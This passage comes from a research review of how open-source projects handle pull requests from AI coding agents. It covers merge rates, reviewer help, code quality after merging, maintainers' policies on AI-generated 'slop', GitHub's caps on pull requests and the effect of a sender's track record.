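| Agent failures, plus silent closures in the same proportion as explained ones | 23.2% | 23.2% |
| Clear agent failures only | 17.3% | 16.3% |

The last three rows leave out workflow closures. The third is perhaps the most reasonable guess, and the two agents are equal there. But the samples are small enough that each estimate could be off by several points, so the table can't show which agent is better. It does show that about half or more of Devin's apparent failure rate could come from how people used it and how their projects closed PRs.

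The lower figures are estimates of how often the code was at fault, which is a narrower question than whether the project wanted the PR. It makes sense to exclude duplicates when judging an agent's programming. They should be counted when judging whether projects welcome its PRs, because a maintainer still had to deal with them, although whoever assigned the task is partly to blame.

### Human help behind a merge

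The calculation also counts every merge as the agent's own success. Peralta and colleagues read 364 merged PRs and found visible help from reviewers in 56 of them (15.4%). In half of these, the agent revised its work after a reviewer gave feedback, and in the other half a reviewer added commits to the PR. The help usually dealt with missing tests, test settings or the project's conventions, and less often with the main change.

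Almost all of the reviewers' help went to Copilot and Devin. Reviewers had helped with 29 of Copilot's 49 merged PRs and 25 of Devin's 107, but only one of Codex's 167. Codex may have needed as much help, because its operators can correct the code before they open the PR, and GitHub doesn't record those corrections.

Watanabe and colleagues report far more revision, with 45.1% of merged Claude Code PRs changing after the first commit. They counted any later commit, including those by the agent or its operator, while Peralta and colleagues counted only changes that involved a reviewer. The figure for the matched human PRs was 41.5%, and neither the share of PRs revised nor the amount of revision differed significantly between the two groups. Of the revised agent PRs, 47.7% needed bug fixes.

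Most agent PRs had no recorded review by a human or an AI. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found none on 61.38% of the 33,596 PRs in AIDev's main subset, merged or not. More than half of the rest had only AI reviewers. Just 5,350, about 16% of all the PRs, had a human reviewer. Peralta and colleagues' set of "human-reviewed" PRs is nearly twice that size, although it comes from a narrower group of repositories in the same dataset. Many of those PRs therefore probably had at most an ordinary comment, and their paper describes some that closed with no comments.

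In repositories that had PRs from both agents and humans, Duma and colleagues found that agents' PRs were reviewed about as often as humans'. There, 71% of agents' PRs and 65% of humans' had some review, and a person took part in reviewing about 30% of the agents' PRs and 31% of the humans'. The low overall figure seems to come largely from repositories where little review takes place.

About 26% of people's comments on agents' PRs in these shared repositories were instructions to an AI tool, such as a request to fix a failing check, compared with under 2% of those on human PRs. Even the comments that Duma and colleagues classed as human review include short ones like "lgtm" ("looks good to me"), so a recorded review doesn't prove that anyone read the code closely.

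Many reviewer comments may also be a bad sign for an agent's PR. In Yoshioka and colleagues' model, each additional reviewer comment was associated with 2.7% higher odds of a merge for a human's PR and 2.8% lower odds for an agent's. They suggest that heavy review of an agent's PR reflects how much correction it needs.

### Code quality after the merge

A merged PR can still introduce problems. *Beyond Bug Fixes* (Cynthia, Muttakin and Roy, 2026) used SonarQube to check code before and after 1,210 merged bug fixes by agents in Python projects. SonarQube checks code against a list of known faults and poor coding practices. Of these fixes, 190 (15.7%) introduced at least one new issue.

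About 90% of the 1,190 issues were "code smells", which make code harder to maintain without necessarily breaking it. Typical examples were repeated text and overly complicated functions. Only 48 issues were bugs, but SonarQube gave 41 of those its highest severity. The most common bug was a function call with the wrong number of arguments, which can crash a program when it reaches that line.

After adjusting for the number of changed lines, Cynthia and colleagues found no statistically significant differences between agents. The raw totals make some agents look much worse than others, but a single PR accounted for 233 of the 331 issues that Cursor's 40 fixes added. The team had no human comparison group, so they can't tell whether 15.7% is unusual. They also didn't check whether the code SonarQube flagged as potentially troublesome actually caused trouble.

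Mazloomzadeh and colleagues compared 2,275 merged PRs by agents with the same number by people. The agents' PRs were about as likely as the human ones to introduce bugs, or less likely, though most of the differences weren't statistically significant.

So agents' merged code doesn't seem to have been buggier than people's, at least in the popular Python projects this study covers. The comparison doesn't include code those projects turned down.

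### Agents released in 2026

None of these merge rates covers an agent released in 2026. *Reliable Mining of Heterogeneous AI Coding-Agent Data* (2026) uses a copy of AIDev from the end of August 2026, but the data in it ends in October 2025. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues' data ends a month later. They found that merge rates stayed fairly stable between a repository's first agent PRs and its most recent ones, but those PRs span a year at most, so the finding is weak evidence about later models.

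Newer datasets measure other things. Farrag analyses reviewers' comments on PRs up to the end of September 2026. *Testing with Coding Agents* (2026) covers 18,375 merged Java PRs made with agents, 40% of which were merged in the last two months of the study period. Claude Code contributed to about 29% of the PRs in this dataset, compared with just over 1% of those in AIDev's main subset. The median time to merge was 0.6 hours for agent PRs and 9.7 hours for human PRs, so very quick merges have continued with a different mix of agents. However, most of the repositories are tiny, with a median of three stars, and a dataset of only merged PRs can't give a merge rate.

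The reasons for closing PRs have probably shifted since 2025. Better agents should write fewer wrong fixes and fail fewer tests, but their programming skill does much less to stop two people from assigning the same bug to agents or to get maintainers to explain why they closed a PR. Duplicates and unexplained closures may therefore now make up a larger share of rejected PRs.

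## The cost of review and the limits projects have set

Every pull request (PR) takes maintainers' attention, whether or not they merge it. With coding agents, PRs take much less effort to write but not much less to review. In 2026, many projects responded by limiting who may send PRs, how many they may send, and how much AI help they may use.

### Cheap to write, slow to review

Writing a PR used to take enough effort that many people gave up before sending one. Robles and German (2026), in *You can contribute if you*, argue that this helped maintainers because it limited the number of PRs and meant that anyone who did send one had shown some commitment, so coaching them might be worthwhile even if the patch was weak. With an agent, people can produce a tidy PR for a project they have never used.

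*Reviewing the AI PR Deluge, Late 2026* (Lamb, 2026) describes the effect on Apache DataFusion, an open-source engine for querying data that Lamb helps maintain. The project had about 300 open PRs in the summer of 2026 and 500 by mid-October. The number of accounts opening their first PR there each month more than tripled between June and October. One account opened 12 PRs in under three hours.

Lamb doesn't give an average review time, so the table below assumes 10 or 30 minutes per PR to illustrate how much time one round of review would take.

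| | PRs | At 10 minutes each | At 30 minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| One account's PRs in under three hours | 12 | 2 hours | 6 hours |
| Growth in open PRs from summer to mid-October | 200 | 33 hours | 100 hours |
| All open PRs in mid-October | 500 | 83 hours | 250 hours |

Reviewing the 500 open PRs at 30 minutes each would take one person more than six 40-hour weeks. The single account sent more than four PRs an hour, so a reviewer who spent over 15 minutes on each would have fallen behind that account alone.

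Many PRs also need several rounds of review. One DataFusion PR began with 1,526 added lines, including long, obscure comments. Lamb repeatedly asked the author to read the comments and rewrite them in their own words, and the PR shrank to 1,164 lines. Another shrank from more than 1,200 changed lines to 191. The merged code was much better, but maintainers had spent time on problems that the contributors could have fixed before submitting.

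In some of these exchanges, nobody learned anything. Lamb wrote in *My plan for reviewing PRs in Open Source Projects* (2026) that review comments often brought a reply within minutes that looked like an agent's unedited output. Lamb could have given the instructions in those comments to an agent directly.

The flood of pull requests also tied up the servers that run DataFusion's tests, and on some days jobs took more than seven hours to start. The project now runs these tests in each contributor's own copy of the code, using the contributor's computing allowance, and the wait is back to minutes. It was fairly easy to move the computing to contributors, but much harder to move the work of deciding whether a change makes sense.

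### Pull requests that maintainers called slop

For *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests*, Hugo Raskin, Xavier Devroey and Benoît Vanderose looked for PRs that maintainers had explicitly marked as unwanted AI output. They searched 10,000 popular and mature GitHub repositories for PRs with "slop" or a similar term, such as "ai spam", in the title or a label. After removing 173 false matches, they had 1,786 PRs opened between July 2024 and July 2026.

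These PRs came from 76 repositories, under 1% of those searched, and half of the 76 had fewer than five each. The monthly number rose from 13 in September 2025 to 342 in May 2026, then stayed about level until the data ended. These are minimum figures, because many maintainers close such PRs without using any of the search terms. Some of the rise may reflect wider use of the word "slop".

Projects merged only 11 of the PRs that maintainers had labeled as slop. They closed 97.9% without merging them, half of these within about six hours. That percentage is not a rejection rate for AI-generated code in general, because a maintainer who labels a PR as slop has usually already decided against it.

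Most of the slop PRs were small, with a median of 33 lines added, two lines deleted and two files changed. Of these PRs, 94.1% added more lines than they deleted, but the paper doesn't report the share for ordinary PRs. The median numbers of commits and changed files were the same as for 166,884 PRs from before AI coding tools. About two thirds of the slop PRs linked to an issue, compared with at most 15% in AIDev's main subset, so linking to an issue didn't guarantee that maintainers would welcome a PR. Only 13.9% of the slop PRs disclosed the use of AI from the start, and another 1.6% did so after a maintainer asked.

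The researchers also recorded why maintainers flagged or closed each PR. The table shows the ten most common entries, and a PR can count towards more than one.

| Maintainer's reason | All repositories | Without the two largest sources |
|---|---|---|
| None given | 439 | 100 |
| Broke the project's AI policy | 141 | 90 |
| Changes made no sense | 122 | 99 |
| "Looks AI to me" | 117 | 79 |
| Pointless change | 92 | 73 |
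| Broke other contribution rules | 88 | 87 |
| Author's profile | 82 | 68 |
| Duplicate of another open PR | 76 | 48 |
| Not enough evidence of testing | 67 | 64 |
| Incorrect fix | 64 | 56 |

The two largest sources are huggingface/transformers, a library of AI models, and pallets/click, a Python toolkit for command-line programs. Together they received 745 of the PRs, about 42%. Leaving them out reduces the share with no stated reason from about 25% to 10%, so the unexplained closures came largely from these two projects. The paper's counts don't support the claim in its abstract that most of the PRs were closed without a reason.

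Maintainers cited an incorrect fix or a failed build only 106 times in all. They more often pointed to a broken rule, or said the change was pointless or made no sense. A maintainer who writes "Looks AI to me" is guessing where the code came from, and may sometimes be wrong. Pull request authors protested in 4.1% of cases, and some said they hadn't used AI.

### The comparison with a denial-of-service attack

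A denial-of-service attack sends a server so many requests that it can't answer the legitimate ones. In *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source*, Afroz, Miller and colleagues (2026) argue that AI-generated contributions overwhelm reviewers in the same way. They collected weekly PR data from 294 widely used repositories and fitted a statistical model to the data from 2023 and 2024. They used the model to forecast 2025 as if earlier patterns had continued, then compared this forecast with the actual 2025 data.

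| | Number of PRs compared with forecast | Merge rate compared with forecast |
|---|---|---|
| All contributors | +6.8% | −1.1% |
| People who contributed more than once | +6.9% | −3.5% |
| One-time contributors | +5.8% | −18.2% |

The increase is about 520 PRs a week, or fewer than two per repository. Some projects had far larger increases. Kibana, Elastic's data-visualization tool, averaged 364 PRs a week in 2024 and 545 in 2025. But across the whole sample, the number of PRs grew by more than the merge rate fell, which implies that projects merged more PRs than forecast. This differs from a denial-of-service attack, which reduces the number of legitimate requests that get through.

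Repeat contributors sent about 497 of the 520 extra PRs. One-time contributors sent only about 25 more a week than forecast, but their merge rate was about nine percentage points below the expected rate of roughly 50%. Their PRs may have become worse, or maintainers may have become less willing to accept work from people they didn't know. The study can't distinguish between these explanations because it didn't record who used AI.

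The exact percentages are also doubtful. The merge rate for all contributors fell by less than the rate for either group, which is hard to explain when the groups' relative sizes barely changed. Each row has its own forecast, and the forecasts aren't quite consistent with each other. The study also had no comparison group, so other changes in 2025 could have contributed to the results.

The data ends in December 2025, before DataFusion's backlog grew and agents' share of new PRs on GitHub more than doubled. "Denial of service" seems too strong for the average popular project in 2025, but it better describes what happened at DataFusion the following autumn.

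### Review time as a shared pasture

*AI Slop and the Software Commons* (Baltes, Cheong and Treude, 2026) describes the problem as a tragedy of the commons. The idea comes from Garrett Hardin's 1968 example of herders who share a pasture. A herder who adds an animal keeps all the profit, but everyone shares the damage from overgrazing, so each herder has a reason to keep adding animals until the pasture is ruined. In open source, the sender of a PR gets the fix or the credit, while reviewers spend their time checking the PR.

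Their evidence comes from *An Endless Stream of AI Slop* (2026), an earlier study in which they analysed 1,154 posts from 15 discussion threads on Reddit and Hacker News. In one post, a developer described a team with six reviewers and 30 PRs a day. The researchers chose threads where people had used the phrase "AI slop", so the posts can show what developers object to but not how common the problem is.

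Baltes and colleagues also argue that better AI won't necessarily solve the problem. The data-transfer tool curl used to pay for reports of security flaws, but ended the scheme in January 2026 after a flood of plausible but unfounded AI-generated reports. By October, its maintainer Daniel Stenberg said that invented reports had largely disappeared. But accurate ones were still arriving in large numbers, and were often repetitive and hundreds of lines long. The Linux kernel's security list had a similar problem, because different people ran the same AI tools and reported the same bugs. If a person has to check even part of each contribution, the total work still grows with the number of contributions.

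Unlike Hardin's herders, who couldn't keep each other out of the pasture, maintainers can close a PR unread, though many have been reluctant to. Lamb used to think the project owed a review to anyone who had made the effort to learn its code and process. Review time is open to everyone only as long as maintainers feel this obligation, and Lamb no longer feels it towards people who send an agent's work without reviewing it.

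Baltes and colleagues draw their remedies from Elinor Ostrom, who studied communities that had preserved shared resources by making and enforcing their own rules. They suggest that every contributor, whether or not they use AI, should explain what they checked by hand and how they tested the change. Maintainers would return incomplete PRs and restrict a contributor only after repeated violations. The paper doesn't test these proposals. Developers could also penalize agents during training for the review time they take up, but maintainers don't control training, so they have had to write rules for the people who run the agents.

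### What AI policies require

Most written policies on AI allow its use. In *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]*, Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli (2026) searched the 2,000 most popular GitHub repositories, found AI policies in 245 of them, and added those of 36 well-known projects and organizations.

| What the policy does | Share of 281 policies |
|---|---|
| Permits or encourages AI for code | 83.3% |
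| Forbids AI for code | 14.9% |
| Requires a person to understand, review or test the work | 67.3% |
| Requires contributors to disclose AI use | 48.8% |
| Holds the human contributor accountable | 43.4% |
| Forbids AI-written comments and discussion | 27.8% |

Nearly twice as many policies forbid AI in conversation as in code. This fits Lamb's complaint, since a maintainer who asks a question wants to know what the contributor understands, and an agent's reply doesn't show that. But the researchers found policies for only about one in eight of the popular repositories, so the permissive majority of those policies may not represent the other repositories.

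Several policies are explicitly meant to save reviewers' time. webpack's *AI Usage Policy* lets contributors use any tools they like, but expects them to be confident that "asking for a review is a good use of scarce maintainer time". Autoware's *AI contribution policy* tells contributors, "You are the first reviewer of your own pull request." The policy of Icechunk, a data-storage project, says, "Generating code with agents is fast and easy. Reviewing it is not." Anyone planning a large AI-assisted change to Icechunk must first open an issue, so that maintainers can decide whether they want the change before anyone has to review it.

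These rules usually hold a person responsible, however much of the code an agent wrote. In its *Policy recommendations*, the Apache Software Foundation tells contributors to review and understand AI-generated code and be able to explain it. This is only guidance, and the foundation's projects set their own rules. Apache DataFusion, for example, welcomes AI-assisted work if a person supervises each task, but rejects PRs from fully autonomous agents.

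Disclosure rules are less consistent. In the policies that Hora and colleagues quote, Apache Kafka accepts a "Co-Authored-By" line in the commit message, while RustPython tells contributors to use "Assisted-by" instead of "Co-authored-by". The Python library Requests requires contributors to remove any tag that names an AI as co-author. An agent that adds the same line everywhere will break some projects' rules. Banning AI co-author lines also makes agents' PRs harder to find for datasets such as AIDev.

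The policies also list penalties. Hora and colleagues counted 188 measures against slop, including 91 warnings that maintainers would close PRs after little or no review and 39 threats to ban or block users. Another 26 ruled out autonomous agents. The policy of the AI tool llama.cpp tells such agents to stop and to remove the project from their list of targets. Maintainers of the terminal program Ghostty add people who send slop to a public list, which blocks their future contributions. Other projects can also consult the list.

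The programming language Zig and the video downloader yt-dlp forbid AI in contributions of any kind. Such a ban is simple to state but hard to enforce, because nobody can verify that contributors have disclosed all their AI use. It also excludes careful users of AI along with careless ones.

### Caps and closed doors

GitHub has turned several of these limits into settings. In February 2026, it let projects turn PRs off or accept them only from collaborators (people with write access). In June, it added a cap on how many PRs each person without write access can have open in a repository. Drafts don't count, and maintainers can exempt contributors they trust. Later that month, GitHub let projects restrict new issues to collaborators too. In August, it let organizations apply the caps to all their repositories at once (*Set pull request limits at the organization level*, 2026).

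A cap is meant to make contributors choose which pull requests to submit. GitHub's *How pull request limits are cutting down the noise* notes that PRs opened by an AI agent count towards the user's limit, so users can't get around it by running more agents. A maintainer of the agent project AutoGPT says there that the cap made the team want to review PRs again. That is encouraging, but GitHub was promoting the feature and gives no before-and-after figures.

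DataFusion's cap of three open PRs would have stopped the account that sent 12 in one go, but it does little about large numbers of people who each send one. Raskin and colleagues traced their 1,786 PRs to 1,074 authors, at least half of whom had only one flagged PR. GitHub also acknowledges that a cap in one repository doesn't stop somebody from sending PRs to hundreds of others. At DataFusion, the number of open PRs was still climbing in December, although it might have climbed faster without the cap.

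Some projects have stopped taking outside PRs while using agents themselves. *PRs NOT Welcome* (MacManus, 2026) names the drawing toolkit tldraw and the agent framework Flue as examples. Flue automatically closes every outside PR and turns it into an issue or a discussion, so the maintainers still learn about the problem but don't have to review a stranger's solution.

Vercel, a web-hosting company, instead set up a group of agents to work through the backlog of its AI SDK, a toolkit for building AI applications. In late June 2026, the project had more than 1,000 open issues and almost 800 PRs. One agent reproduces a reported bug, another writes a fix and a third reviews it. Vercel says that four weeks after the system started, it was writing 25% to 35% of the PRs the project merged and closing 70% to 80% of issues.

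Vercel engineer Lars Grammel explains that the team comes to trust one agent with one set of instructions after seeing it fix a certain type of bug many times. With an outsider's PR, maintainers don't know how the agent was set up or whether anyone checked its work. These projects are evidently willing to merge AI-generated code, but they want to avoid the extra work of reviewing it when they know nothing about how it was produced. Vercel's figures don't show how much reviewer time the system saves, though, or how good the merged fixes are.

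### When AI contributions help

Some maintainers are glad to get these PRs. In *What Maintaining SwiftTerm Taught Me About AI Contributions*, de Icaza (2026) estimates that about 80% of PRs to SwiftTerm, a terminal library, involve AI. Early AI-generated fixes that de Icaza found in other people's copies of the project were often superficial or wrong. Over the past year, contributions have become roughly right, and people who would once have only reported a bug now send a detailed patch.

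De Icaza treats each PR as evidence that a user ran into a real problem. Before reading one closely, de Icaza has AI tools review it, and they often find design flaws that would take hours to trace by hand. If the sender disappears, de Icaza can clean up an important fix and merge it anyway. The AI tools do some of the review work, but the maintainer pays for them and still makes the decision.

In *Please stop flooding our projects with AI slop to furnish your CV*, Neil (2026) describes closing three PRs from one sender without comment. Claude had written the PRs, which made valid corrections to spelling and grammar in code comments. But the sender had no known connection with the project, and Neil concluded that they wanted contributions to show on their profile.

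The two maintainers mainly disagree about why people send PRs, and both may be right about their own projects. Someone who uses SwiftTerm every day can tell whether a patch fixes their problem, whatever wrote it, but a person who asks an agent to find any project with a typo can't tell the maintainers what the project needs. Lamb, who has seen far more PRs than either maintainer could probably handle alone, now prioritizes people who use the software. In Lamb's experience, much AI-generated code is "correct" but solves the wrong problem or one that nobody has.

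De Icaza also objects to rules based on how code was written. The game engine Godot rejected de Icaza's small bug fix, which had already been tested in production, because de Icaza disclosed using AI. De Icaza argues that such rules punish honesty and encourage others to keep quiet about using AI. They also keep good fixes out of the project, and de Icaza's team has roughly 60 to 80 improvements in its own copy of Godot. This is one contributor's account, but it shows a real drawback of a strict policy, because the maintainers never find out how useful the rejected work would have been.

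### The cost to newcomers

Limits based on who sends a PR save time because maintainers can apply them before reading any code, but they also shut out people who have no track record yet. GitHub's *Welcome to the Eternal September of open source* acknowledges that restrictions can fall hardest on first-time contributors acting in good faith. The type checker Mypy closes PRs from new contributors if an AI wrote most of the code, and matplotlib reserves its beginner issues for people who want to learn.

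Afroz and colleagues fear that protecting reviewers now will leave projects short of maintainers later, since today's newcomers are the most likely replacements. In their survey of 229 open-source practitioners, 71% said they were likely to close PRs without review if they had obvious warning signs, but only 34% were likely to recruit more people to help sort the PRs. Closing a PR is quick, while finding and training volunteers takes time that overloaded maintainers don't have. A shortage of maintainers would take years to appear, so data from 2025 can't show whether the fear is justified.

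Lamb used to give newcomers priority because DataFusion needed more people writing code. Agents now produce more code than the project can review, and Lamb says that attending to newcomers has kept established contributors waiting for weeks. Lamb admits that newcomers now need a track record to get a review, which they can't build without reviews, but expects motivated people to find a way.

Maintainers can also close PRs quickly in ways that are easier on newcomers. *Open Source Maintainership in an LLM world* (Wiles, 2026) describes how the web framework Django automatically closes PRs that don't follow its contribution rules and posts a comment explaining what is wrong and how to fix it. Wiles, a member of Django's steering council, says this is working "surprisingly well". The process takes maintainers almost no time, and newcomers who made an honest mistake learn how to correct it and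 try again.

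## How the sender's record affects the decision

Newcomers to DataFusion now need a track record before Lamb will give them priority. Older studies suggest that known contributors already had some advantage on GitHub, but the studies disagree about how much. For coding agents, one of the best predictors of a merge is how often the repository has merged agents' work before. Maintainers may have learned to trust the agents, but some repositories may also have been willing to merge these PRs from the start.

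### People's pull requests before coding agents

Tsay, Dabbish and Herbsleb, in *Influence of Social and Technical Factors for Evaluating Contribution in GitHub* (2014), examined 659,501 closed PRs from 12,482 projects. The projects had accepted 72% of them. The paper reports its results as odds ratios. The odds of a merge are the chance that a PR is merged divided by the chance that it isn't, so a 72% chance means odds of about 2.6 to 1. An odds ratio is the odds in one group divided by the odds in another when the other measured factors are equal. A ratio of 1 means no difference.

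Submitters who followed the person deciding on their PR, so that GitHub showed them that person's activity, had 2.87 times the odds of a merge of those who didn't. That would raise a 72% chance of a merge to about 88%. Write access to the project multiplied the odds by 1.64, and including tests multiplied them by only 1.17. Previous activity in the project also raised the odds. Long discussions usually went with rejection, but they lowered the odds only a little for people with a long history in the project.

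Tsay and colleagues suggest that trust makes a PR easier to review. A maintainer who knows the sender may assume that they ran the tests and followed the project's style, and so skip those checks. But the researchers seem to have recorded who followed whom only when they collected the data, so some senders may have started following the maintainer after the merge.

Gousios, Pinzger and van Deursen (2014), in *An Exploratory Study of the Pull-based Software Development Model*, found a much smaller role for the sender. They trained a program to predict the decisions on 166,884 PRs in 291 projects, and it did this well using only three facts: how often people had recently changed the same files, how large the project was, and how many files the PR changed. The sender's track record mattered more for speed, and developers who had sent more PRs to a project generally had theirs merged faster.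 Core members and outsiders had about the same chance of acceptance.

The two papers measured different things, so they don't necessarily contradict each other. A factor can change a PR's odds of being merged and still add little to a prediction of the outcome, especially when projects merge about 85% of PRs, as they did in Gousios and colleagues' sample.

Insiders can also merge their own work, an advantage that doesn't depend on a reviewer's trust. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Pull Request Decision Explained*, studied 3.3 million PRs and found that the submitter also made the final decision on 43.6% of them. Whether the submitter and the decision-maker were the same person was the strongest factor in their model. Core members' PRs were accepted more often overall, but being a core member made almost no difference when somebody else made the decision (odds ratio of 1.02).

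More recent evidence suggests that a record in the same repository does help. *Building Digital Societies as Ecosystems* (2026) studied people who contribute outside their usual community. Projects merged 87.3% of PRs from contributors who had already sent at least eleven to the same repository, compared with 68.6% from first-time submitters. After adjusting for the repository and the year, contributors with ten times as many earlier PRs there had 1.7 times the odds of acceptance. Earlier PRs to the surrounding community made no detectable difference. Part of the experienced group's advantage is probably due to people giving up after their first PRs fail, which leaves the better or luckier contributors in that group.

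### Comparing agents' performance fixes

Qi and colleagues separate the sender's history from the patch more carefully than most studies of agents, partly because they look only at performance fixes. They started with the 71,677 agent PRs from the better-known repositories in version 4 of AIDev, and used a text filter to select 7,660 whose titles or descriptions suggested such a fix. Two language models classified each of these, with a third settling disagreements, which left 1,613. Three of the researchers then checked those by hand and confirmed 1,262 fixes in 582 repositories.

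A PR counted only if its main change made the software itself use less time, memory or other resources. Speeding up the project's tests, for example, didn't count. At the time of the snapshot, 157 of the qualifying PRs were still open, and projects had merged 625 of the other 1,105 (57%).

The researchers then fitted a series of regression models, which estimate each fix's chance of being merged from its measured properties. The first model used basic properties such as the patch's size, and each later model added another group of factors. If a new group adds useful information, the estimates move closer to the actual decisions.

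The table shows this improvement as a pseudo R², a measure of fit. It is 0 if a model does no better than giving every fix the same chance, and it approaches 1 as the predictions become certain and correct. It isn't the percentage of decisions that the model gets right.

| Factors added to the model | Pseudo R² | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Basic properties, including size, tests, cause of the slowness and the repository's stars | 0.053 | 0.053 |
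| The agent and the style of its description | 0.119 | 0.066 |
| The shape of the patch | 0.144 | 0.025 |
| Whether it adds new files or shared components | 0.145 | 0.001 |
| The repository's history with agents and the account's standing there | 0.232 | 0.087 |

History improved the fit most, even though it was added last and could only contribute information that the other groups had missed. Most of the gain in the second row came from knowing which agent sent the fix, and the style of the description added only 0.013. Removing the agent and its description from the full model lowered the fit only from 0.232 to 0.217, so much of the apparent difference between agents overlaps with other factors, such as which repositories receive their work.

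Repositories with more stars merged fewer of these fixes, but this effect disappeared once the model included their history with agents. Popular projects may have been as likely to merge the fixes as less popular ones with a similar history. Even the full model, though, leaves much of the variation unexplained.

### Repositories that had merged agents' work before

For each performance fix, Qi and colleagues calculated the share of agent PRs that the repository had merged, counting only decisions made before the fix arrived. Repositories merged 33% of the fixes when that share was 40% or less, 57% when it was between 40% and about 90%, and 84% when it was higher.

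In the full model, the odds ratio for this earlier merge rate is 13.7, comparing a repository that had merged every previous agent PR with one that had merged none. Going from an earlier merge rate of 40% to 90% multiplies the odds by about 3.7, so a fix with a 33% chance of being merged at a 40% repository would have about a 65% chance at a 90% one. The odds ratio is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 6.3 to 30, but even the low end is a large effect.

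The pattern was similar for the particular agent's record, meaning how many of its PRs the same repository had already merged.

| The agent's record in the repository | Performance fixes merged |
|---|---|
| No earlier PRs | 37% |
| Earlier PRs, but none merged | 31% |
| 1–4 merged | 51% |
| 5–19 merged | 58% |
| 20 or more merged | 70% |

Some of the link between a repository's past merge rate and whether its next PR is merged comes from developers who run Codex on their own projects and routinely merge its work. In the repositories with the highest merge rates, developers merged 96% of Codex's fixes, and 97% of those merged fixes had no reviewer other than the account holder.

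But Copilot can't merge its own PRs, and its results also varied with the repository. Repositories with the lowest merge rates for agents merged 37% of its fixes, while those with the highest merged 79%. The grouping uses a merge rate that includes later decisions, so it probably exaggerates the difference somewhat.

Another of the paper's figures is harder to trust. Projects merged only 3 of 48 fixes from accounts that GitHub listed as having no association with the repository. The researchers fetched that label after the decisions, and a bot account loses the label once the repository merges one of the bot's PRs. If GitHub returned the current label, a successful first PR would have moved the account out of this group. The last row of the regression table also includes the label, so the gain of 0.087 in that row may be too high. The earlier merge rate doesn't have this problem.

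The table of records mostly compares different repositories and doesn't follow the same maintainers as they get to know an agent, so it doesn't show that an agent earns trust with each merge. A repository can only reach 20 merges if it's willing to merge agents' work. The merge rates that Mazloomzadeh and colleagues tracked also stayed fairly stable. They should have risen if maintainers were steadily gaining trust, unless the agents were also moving on to harder tasks.

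In *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests*, an account's past success rate with AI-generated PRs strongly predicted whether a new one would be accepted, with an odds ratio of 10.13. That could reflect the person's skill, their reputation, or simply that they work in projects that accept PRs readily.

The choice of repository seems to matter more for agents than for people. Russo compared agent and human PRs in the same 280 repositories. The variance between repositories in how long they took to merge or close PRs was 1.76 times as large for agents' PRs as for people's. In a repository one standard deviation slower than average, the typical wait was about 2.8 times as long as in an average repository for an agent, and 2.2 times as long for a person. Rejections followed the same pattern.

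A rough measure of the agent operator's role in the project explained little of this difference. However, agents' PRs also varied more in size between repositories than people's did, so part of the difference may have existed before review.

### Where agents' pull requests fall behind

To compare agents with people under the same maintainers, Qi and colleagues collected PRs of all kinds from five repositories: airbyte, cal.com, crewAI, liam and onlook. The PRs dated from January to June 2025, and almost all of the agents' PRs came from Devin.

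| | Agents (1,059 PRs) | People (953 PRs) |
|---|---|---|
| Received a review or comment from another account | 89% | 95% |
| Received approval from another account | 35% | 53% |
| Merged, among approved PRs | 95% | 96% |
| Merged, among unapproved PRs | 12% | 61% |
| Merged overall | 41% | 80% |
| Merged by someone other than the author | 39% | 35% |

Agents' PRs were about half as likely to be merged as people's, much like those of the older bots that Wyrich and colleagues studied. Nearly every approved PR was merged, whoever wrote it. The gap arose earlier, because agents got approval less often and people often didn't need it. Submitters themselves merged 88% of the human PRs that went in without anyone else's approval.

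As a rough estimate from the table, projects would have merged about 56% of agents' PRs instead of 41% if agents had received approval as often as people did and nothing else had changed. That would close 15 points of the 39-point gap. The other 24 points come almost entirely from unapproved human PRs, most of which their authors merged themselves.

Lack of approval can't explain the gap at airbyte. Other people approved only 17 of 162 human PRs there, but 72 of 169 agent PRs. The project still merged far more of the human PRs, because their authors merged 136 of the 145 that nobody had approved.

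Qi and colleagues point out that agents and people have similar merge rates (39% and 35%) if only merges by someone other than the author count. This probably makes their treatment look more equal than it was, because authors merged roughly 45% of the human PRs themselves, and those PRs never needed anyone else to merge them. Of the remaining human PRs, other people merged about 64%, compared with roughly 40% for agents. This comparison is crude, since self-merged PRs may have been unusual, but it suggests that self-merging doesn't fully explain the difference in merge rates between agents and people.

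### The same two lines from a bot and a person

At crewAI, a framework for building AI agents, the gap between human and agent PRs was mainly in approval. Other accounts approved 205 of 284 human PRs but only 31 of 283 agent PRs. In one pair of PRs, a bot and a person proposed the same deletion, which allows a nearly direct comparison.

Devin submitted its version first. The PR removed two lines that, according to its description, added an agent's tool results to the model's prompt a second time. Two minutes later, a maintainer's account posted a comment that began, "This review was made by a crew of AI Agents". Nobody approved the PR, and Devin closed it for inactivity after eight days.

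About four weeks later, a developer opened a PR that deleted the same two lines. Another contributor approved it within seven minutes, and the developer merged it seven minutes after that. The same thing happened with two other performance fixes that agents proposed at crewAI. In each case, the project merged the same deletion after a person proposed it.

The deletion was the same, so the quality of the patch can't explain the different outcomes. But maintainers may not have read Devin's patch at all, so the case doesn't show that they rejected it because a bot had sent it. In 162 of crewAI's 283 agent PRs, the automated review was the only comment from another account, so the 89% in the table overstates how much human attention agents received.

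The developer may also have asked a colleague for a quick approval, which Devin apparently didn't do. Or the team may have become more interested in the problem during those four weeks. Any of these would make the human PR more likely to succeed, even if nobody had a low opinion of agents' code.

### Earned trust or bias against the sender

Maintainers can have good reason to favour a familiar sender. If an agent's earlier PRs to a project worked well, the next one probably needs less checking. A repository that merges many of an agent's PRs may also have given it good instructions and suitable tasks, in which case the maintainers would be accepting more PRs because the work is better.

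An agent's record is harder to interpret than a person's. Twenty merged PRs from one developer are some evidence of that developer's judgment, but twenty from Devin may come from several operators and more than one version of the underlying model, so they are weaker evidence about whoever assigned the next task. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) makes the related point that reviewers may need to interpret contributor history and ownership differently when they think an AI wrote much of a PR.

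Maintainers may also care who will answer for the code later. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), which asked practitioners how they judge human and AI-authored PRs, concludes that reviewers need to know who can support the claims behind a generated change. If so, a maintainer could reasonably prefer a colleague's PR to an identical one from a bot, because the colleague will be there if something breaks. That is a good reason to be cautious with a large patch, but a weak reason to leave a two-line deletion unread.

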